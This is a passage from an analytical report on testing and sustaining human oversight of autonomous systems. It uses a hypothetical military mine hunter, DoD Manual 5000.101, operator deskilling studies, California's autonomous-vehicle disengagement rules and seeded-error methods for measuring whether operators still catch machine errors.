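| Wrong | 20 | Correct 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | | 184 | 16 |

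The crews let through 12 of the system's 20 wrong decisions, or 60% of the errors they were supposed to catch. A programme could still truthfully report that human supervision improved the result, because the crews and the system together succeed in 92% of runs, compared with 90% for the system alone.

Even the small improvement is uncertain. The crews changed the outcome in only 12 runs, eight for the better and four for the worse. If they were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time. Testers would need more than 1,100 runs for an 80% chance of confirming an effect of this size. The estimated share of errors corrected is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%.

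Testers could get a better estimate of that share by including more machine errors, but crews would then start to expect them. A compromise is to keep errors rare for each crew and use more crews.

As with set-up errors, there is a break-even point. Crews with these habits improve the success rate only if the system is wrong in more than about 5% of runs. If it were wrong in 1% of runs instead of 10%, they would lower the success rate from 99% to about 97%.

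To fill in such a table, testers need to know what the system would have done without the crew. If the system displays a recommendation, they can record it before the crew acts. If the system acts continuously, they can replay the run in a simulator without the crew. A replay is less certain because small differences in timing or sensor noise may change the software's decision. Testers should therefore repeat each replay several times.

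The department recommends recording data from inside the vehicle's software to diagnose why the vehicle made a decision. This can distinguish a bad sensor reading from a bad rule. Testers can combine this data with the operator interviews and behavioural measures to determine whether the 12 missed errors need a software fix, a better display or different training. They should also compare the results with those of skilled people doing the same job by hand, where such a baseline exists, because a 92% success rate would be worse than existing practice if the crew of a conventional minesweeper achieves 97%.

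### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets requirements for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024. Its requirements on human-machine integration include evaluating:

- the tasks of the whole system, including the human, and what might prevent success
- usability
- accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and workload
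- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected limits
- confidence between the user and the system
- whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm
- the instructions and resources that users receive
- how effective and suitable the human-machine team is

The requirement to test reactions to unexpected behaviour is the most relevant to rare interventions, and a programme can't meet it with routine missions. The item on confidence needs care because users may be confident in a system that is wrong. The list doesn't include pass marks or numbers of trials, so the programme has to choose its own and justify them.

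Each test strategy must explain how the programme will evaluate human-machine teaming and include simulation to support tests of infrequent and dangerous conditions. For AI models, testers have to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. It makes sense to withhold seeded failures from developers too. Developers who know them in advance may tune the alerts to those cases, and the results will then overstate how well crews handle other failures.

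The manual covers AI in general but concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, as well as generative AI and other advanced types, until methods for testing them mature. A mine hunter that learned to classify sonar images from labelled examples would be covered. One that learned to steer by trial and error in a simulator would not, and neither would a language model that turns an officer's order into mission settings. (Oddly, the manual still requires test plans to consider "hallucinations", a problem associated mainly with generative AI.)

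This exclusion leaves a gap where operators may need the most help, because such systems are hard to predict. The systems must still undergo operational testing with trained operators in realistic conditions, because the department's broader instruction has no such exclusion. But the manual's specific list doesn't apply to programmes that use these kinds of AI, so they should adopt it voluntarily.

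The department, now also called the Department of War, had not revised the manual by mid-2026. An 11 July 2026 copy of *DoW Issuances*, the department's official list of manuals, still gave the December 2024 date and no later change.

### Who checks the tests

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) wrote the manual and oversees tests of selected weapons. The military services have their own test teams, but DOT&E independently checks their plans and results. DOT&E must approve any exception to the manual for a programme on its oversight list.

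In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote in a memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

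Sources differ on the size of the office before the cut. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 positions before the cut, of which 106 were filled. By either count, the office has regained only some of the positions it lost. Naval warfare, the area most relevant to a mine hunter, fell from 15 positions to 6, then rose to 8.

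DOT&E's workload also fell, but by a smaller proportion than its civilian positions. Its oversight list had 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. There were between two and three programmes per civilian position before the cut, depending on which count is right, and nearly four in January 2026. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

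Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. This is a warning from people whose office had lost most of its staff, and GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Human-machine tests need specialist judgment, because a reviewer without that background may accept a 92% success rate without asking how many machine errors the crews let through.

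Systems developed quickly may get the least scrutiny. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes in the "middle tier", a faster route for developing and fielding new equipment. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

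Learning from other programmes' results has also become harder. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), DOT&E has removed its reports from public view, and reading them now requires a department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to piece together US weaknesses from the reports. That risk is real, but the change also prevents outside researchers from checking whether similar operator errors recur across weapons.

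A programme can't assume that DOT&E will catch a weak test of its operators, but it can ask another service's test team to review the plan before the trials and give that team the full record of seeded failures, missed errors and repeated attempts. The review takes a few weeks of specialists' time, and it works only if the reviewers can object to the test without the programme manager's approval.

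## Checking oversight after the system is fielded

A test covers one version of the software, the crews who took part and the missions the programme planned. All of these change once the mine hunter is in service, so the programme has to keep checking whether its operators can still catch errors.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that confidence in a military AI system must depend on continuing work to maintain it, including "periodic or event-driven revalidation". Their reasons mostly concern the machine, such as retrained software, worn sensors and conditions that differ from its training data, but the people who oversee it also change.

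### Why a passed test expires

A software update can make a system more accurate but its operators worse at catching its errors. Suppose the mine hunter labels 90 of every 100 contacts correctly. Its operator has learned where the errors occur, checks those contacts closely and corrects 8 of the 10 wrong labels, so 98 end up right. After an update, the software labels 94 correctly, but five of the six remaining errors are on contacts that the old version labelled correctly. If the operator keeps checking only the kinds of contacts that the old version got wrong, at most 95 labels end up right.

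Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a 2019 experiment. Updates that made an AI more accurate could worsen the combined results of the AI and the people it advised. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 85 out of 90, or 94%. Developers can calculate it before release. They can also show operators the contacts on which the two versions disagree, which would help more than announcing that accuracy has improved.

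Operators can also become too sure of their mental models when the system hasn't been updated. After 200 smooth missions, an operator may forget a limit that has never mattered, or dismiss the first sign that the vehicle is near it. Crews also find uses that nobody tested. If the mine hunter maps the seabed well, a crew will probably use it to search for a lost anchor in water it wasn't designed for.

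### What pilots lose and what they keep

The best evidence on skill loss comes from aviation, where autopilots have done most of the flying for decades. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

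Hand-flying skills can deteriorate too. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct flight path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. But long-haul pilots make few landings of any kind, so this comparison shows the effect of too little practice and can't isolate the effect of automation.

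The two studies are compatible, because a pilot may fly less precisely and still fly adequately. Casner's result is more worrying for the mine hunter. Pressing "halt" takes almost no skill, but operators need a good deal of skill to work out from a drifting track and a battery warning that the vehicle is lost, and they rarely need to do it.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

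| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. In a commentary published with the study, the endoscopist Omer Ahmad called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling from AI.

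The study was observational, however. After the AI arrived, the examination date randomly determined whether a doctor used it, but nobody randomised patients or doctors between the "before" and "after" periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might explain the fall.

The rate with AI somewhat supports this objection. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, their results with AI should have been at least as good as their old results without it. Instead, the results with AI were about 3 points lower, although a gap of that size could be chance. Busier doctors or different patients would lower both rates, but so would doctors who had started to look less carefully whether or not the AI was on. A trial could separate these explanations by introducing the AI at randomly chosen centres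 first and comparing unaided work at all the centres.

If the loss is real, occasional unaided work may not preserve a skill unless people also find out what they missed. The doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and this did not prevent the fall.

### Logging the interventions that never happened

To notice a decline, the programme has to record what its operators do. For every use of a touchpoint, the log should show:

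- the software version and the number of vehicles the operator was handling
- when the information that called for action appeared, and when the person acted
- what the person did, and what the vehicle would have done otherwise
- whether the input prevented harm, made no difference or made things worse

Software can automatically record most of what operators do, but reviewers have to look for interventions that operators should have made and didn't. They should examine every accident and near miss, and every mission in which an automatic monitor intervened before the operator did. They should also examine a random sample of missions that seemed to go well, because a mission can appear successful even if the system searched the wrong area.

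Suppose reviewers check 60 of 600 uneventful missions and find three in which somebody should have intervened. The best estimate for all 600 is 30, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 83. Such a sample is too small to show whether this year was better than last. It is mainly useful for finding out what kinds of error people miss.

Reviewers should first see only what the operator could see, without knowing how the mission ended, since hindsight makes most warnings look obvious. Someone other than the operator's commander should hold the log, because operators who expect punishment for a mistaken intervention will intervene less, which damages the oversight and the data.

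### When to retest

The programme should decide before the system is fielded which changes will require a new test, because a manager facing a deadline can describe an update as minor to avoid testing it.

| Change | What may no longer be true | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Where the vehicle makes errors and how fast it acts | Repeat the automated fallback tests, have operators predict what the new version will do, and time interventions again if the vehicle's timing has changed |
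| New mission or area | Which limits matter and how much harm an error does | Revise the list of touchpoints and seed errors suited to the new mission |
| Fewer operators, more vehicles or new crews | How much time and experience people have | Run a surge test with the new numbers and test the new crews' first responses |
| New crew procedure | What each command does | Try every affected command in a simulator |

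California's regulators found it hard to define which changes matter. An earlier draft of the state's 2026 rules on automated vehicles would have required companies to submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any "material" modification. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped this requirement after commenters objected that the word was unclear and compliance burdensome. Companies now describe the safety case when they apply for a permit or when the department requests it. The rules still set some narrower triggers. A company must declare the software version of each test vehicle and modify its permit if it changes its training for test drivers. It must also review its plan for dealing with first responders at least once a year and update it in light of incidents.

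A programme can avoid arguments over which changes are "material" by specifying measurable triggers for retesting, such as any change in a warning time, a default setting or the meaning of a command. It can also set a trigger based on operator performance. Suppose crews normally catch 80% of seeded errors, and the programme seeds 20 every quarter. If it retests whenever crews catch 12 or fewer, it will retest unnecessarily in about 3% of quarters. If the catch rate drops to 50%, this rule will trigger a retest within one quarter 87% of the time.

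The programme also needs a response short of grounding every vehicle, or managers will be reluctant to act on a warning. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it seldom did. It can now restrict a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in the vehicle, until the company provides data showing that it has fixed the problem. A navy could likewise limit the mine hunter to sandy seabeds until its crews pass again.

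### Practising what operators rarely do

Operators need regular practice at rare interventions, even if nothing has changed. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 papers on how skills fade without use. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average person below roughly 92% of people's original scores. Performance dropped more on mental tasks than on physical ones, in keeping with Casner's results.

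US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. The mine hunter's programme could start with the same interval, using a simulator, and adjust it based on the results. Assessors should record the first attempt in each session. The exercise should begin with ambiguous symptoms, so that operators practise the diagnosis as well as the command. Operators can also label some recorded contacts without the vehicle's help and then see the right answers, which gives them feedback that ordinary unaided work often lacks.

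These checks take people away from missions. If the programme can't spare people to practise an intervention, it should stop counting that intervention as a safeguard.

### California's disengagement reports

The simplest number in the log is how often people intervene. California published such a figure for automated cars for years. A drop is easy to misread because the system may have improved or people may have stopped noticing its errors. The same problem affects data on how often users interrupt AI agents.

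From 2014, California required companies to report their test cars' disengagements each year. A disengagement occurred when the self-driving mode switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required the driver to take over. The count therefore combined faults the car had detected with errors a person had noticed. In an early Google report described by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, 272 of 341 disengagements were technology failures and drivers initiated the other 69. Only those 69 provide much evidence about whether the drivers were paying attention.

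Companies also counted disengagements differently, which is why Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called them a "messy statistic." It also noted that Waymo's average had improved from 5,600 miles between disengagements to 11,000. The table shows later figures from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
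|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

Nuro's figures might be evidence of unproven technology, as Consumer Watchdog claims, but the software could also have improved while Nuro moved to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. Zoox's 20 disengagements could reflect excellent software, easy routes or drivers who trusted the car too much. Public rankings also give companies a reason to discourage cautious takeovers.

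California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) says that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. By then, the reports also left out most of the driving that mattered. Nearly half of the 9 million test miles were driverless, with no test driver on board to take over, and companies did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits, which cover commercial service.

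### What replaced them in 2026

The rules adopted in April 2026 ended disengagement reporting. The California DMV concluded that the reports gave no "meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies had collectively opposed expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more closely tied to safety. The department now collects several narrower measures.

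| New measure | When companies must report it | What it misses about human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A driver takes over after a system failure | Testing with a driver, and deployment | Failures to which the driver did not respond, and precautionary takeovers |
| A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Driverless testing and deployment | Stops that a remote assistant resolves with advice |
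| Hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Testing | Whether somebody should have acted earlier |
| Crashes | Testing and deployment | Errors that happened to do no harm |

Companies also report their mileage and any police notices of traffic violations. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis have not changed.

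These measures describe the cars better. Hard braking, for example, means a speed drop of at least 3 metres per second at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer, so a computer can count it the same way for every company. Reports on stopped cars are close to a proper touchpoint log, because they must include how many minutes passed before a person drove the car away, what staff tried first, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

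But they show less about the people. The state no longer collects data on precautionary takeovers, which are sometimes false alarms but sometimes the best evidence that a driver is alert. The definition of a stopped car also has a large gap. The California Assembly Transportation Committee cites the San Francisco power cut as an example of such stops, but a taxi that waited in a lane for a remote assistant's answer and then drove on by itself would not meet the definition. A long queue for remote help could therefore go mostly unrecorded in these reports.

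Crash rates are a useful supplement because they measure harm directly. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 170.7 million driverless miles up to December 2025. A low crash rate would be good evidence that the whole service is safe, but it wouldn't show whether remote staff would catch the next wrong answer about a school bus.

### Telling improvement from inattention

Testers can use seeded errors to tell the two explanations apart because they know how many they inserted. Suppose the mine hunter's crews corrected 20 real errors in 1,000 missions last year and 5 in 1,000 this year. Testers also seeded 40 errors each year.

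| | Last year | This year, if the system improved | This year, if crews stopped noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors corrected | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 40 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Estimated real errors in total | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Estimated real errors missed | 20 | 5 | 35 |

The estimate comes from a method that the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed for software bugs in the 1970s. If people catch half of the seeded errors, they have probably caught about half of the real ones too, so the real total is

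real errors corrected × seeded errors inserted / seeded errors caught.

If crews still caught half of all errors, they would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching 5 or fewer of the 40 seeded errors, so the seeded results leave little doubt about which explanation is closer to the truth. The estimated totals are much rougher because they rest on only five real corrections. The formula also allows for both changes happening together.

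The method assumes that seeded errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If crews catch half of the seeded errors but only a quarter of the real ones, and they correct five real errors, the method will estimate 10 real errors when there were about 20. The log review is therefore the best source of realistic seeds, because it shows what people have missed in practice.

Airports test screeners during daily work with Threat Image Projection software, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. This gives managers a catch rate and screeners feedback. But it makes weapons seem more common than they are, so the measured rate may be higher than it would be without the inserted images. A programme that seeds errors to keep its operators alert should keep seeding them for as long as it relies on those operators.

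A company can test whether its drivers still catch driving errors by planting one on a closed track, because planting one in traffic would be too dangerous. It programs the car to ignore a dummy pedestrian and fits an independent brake that stops the car in time. The test driver believes the shift is an ordinary one. If drivers react as promptly as they did a year earlier, a drop in their takeovers on public roads probably reflects better software or easier routes. The company can check this by comparing takeovers on the same streets in both years.
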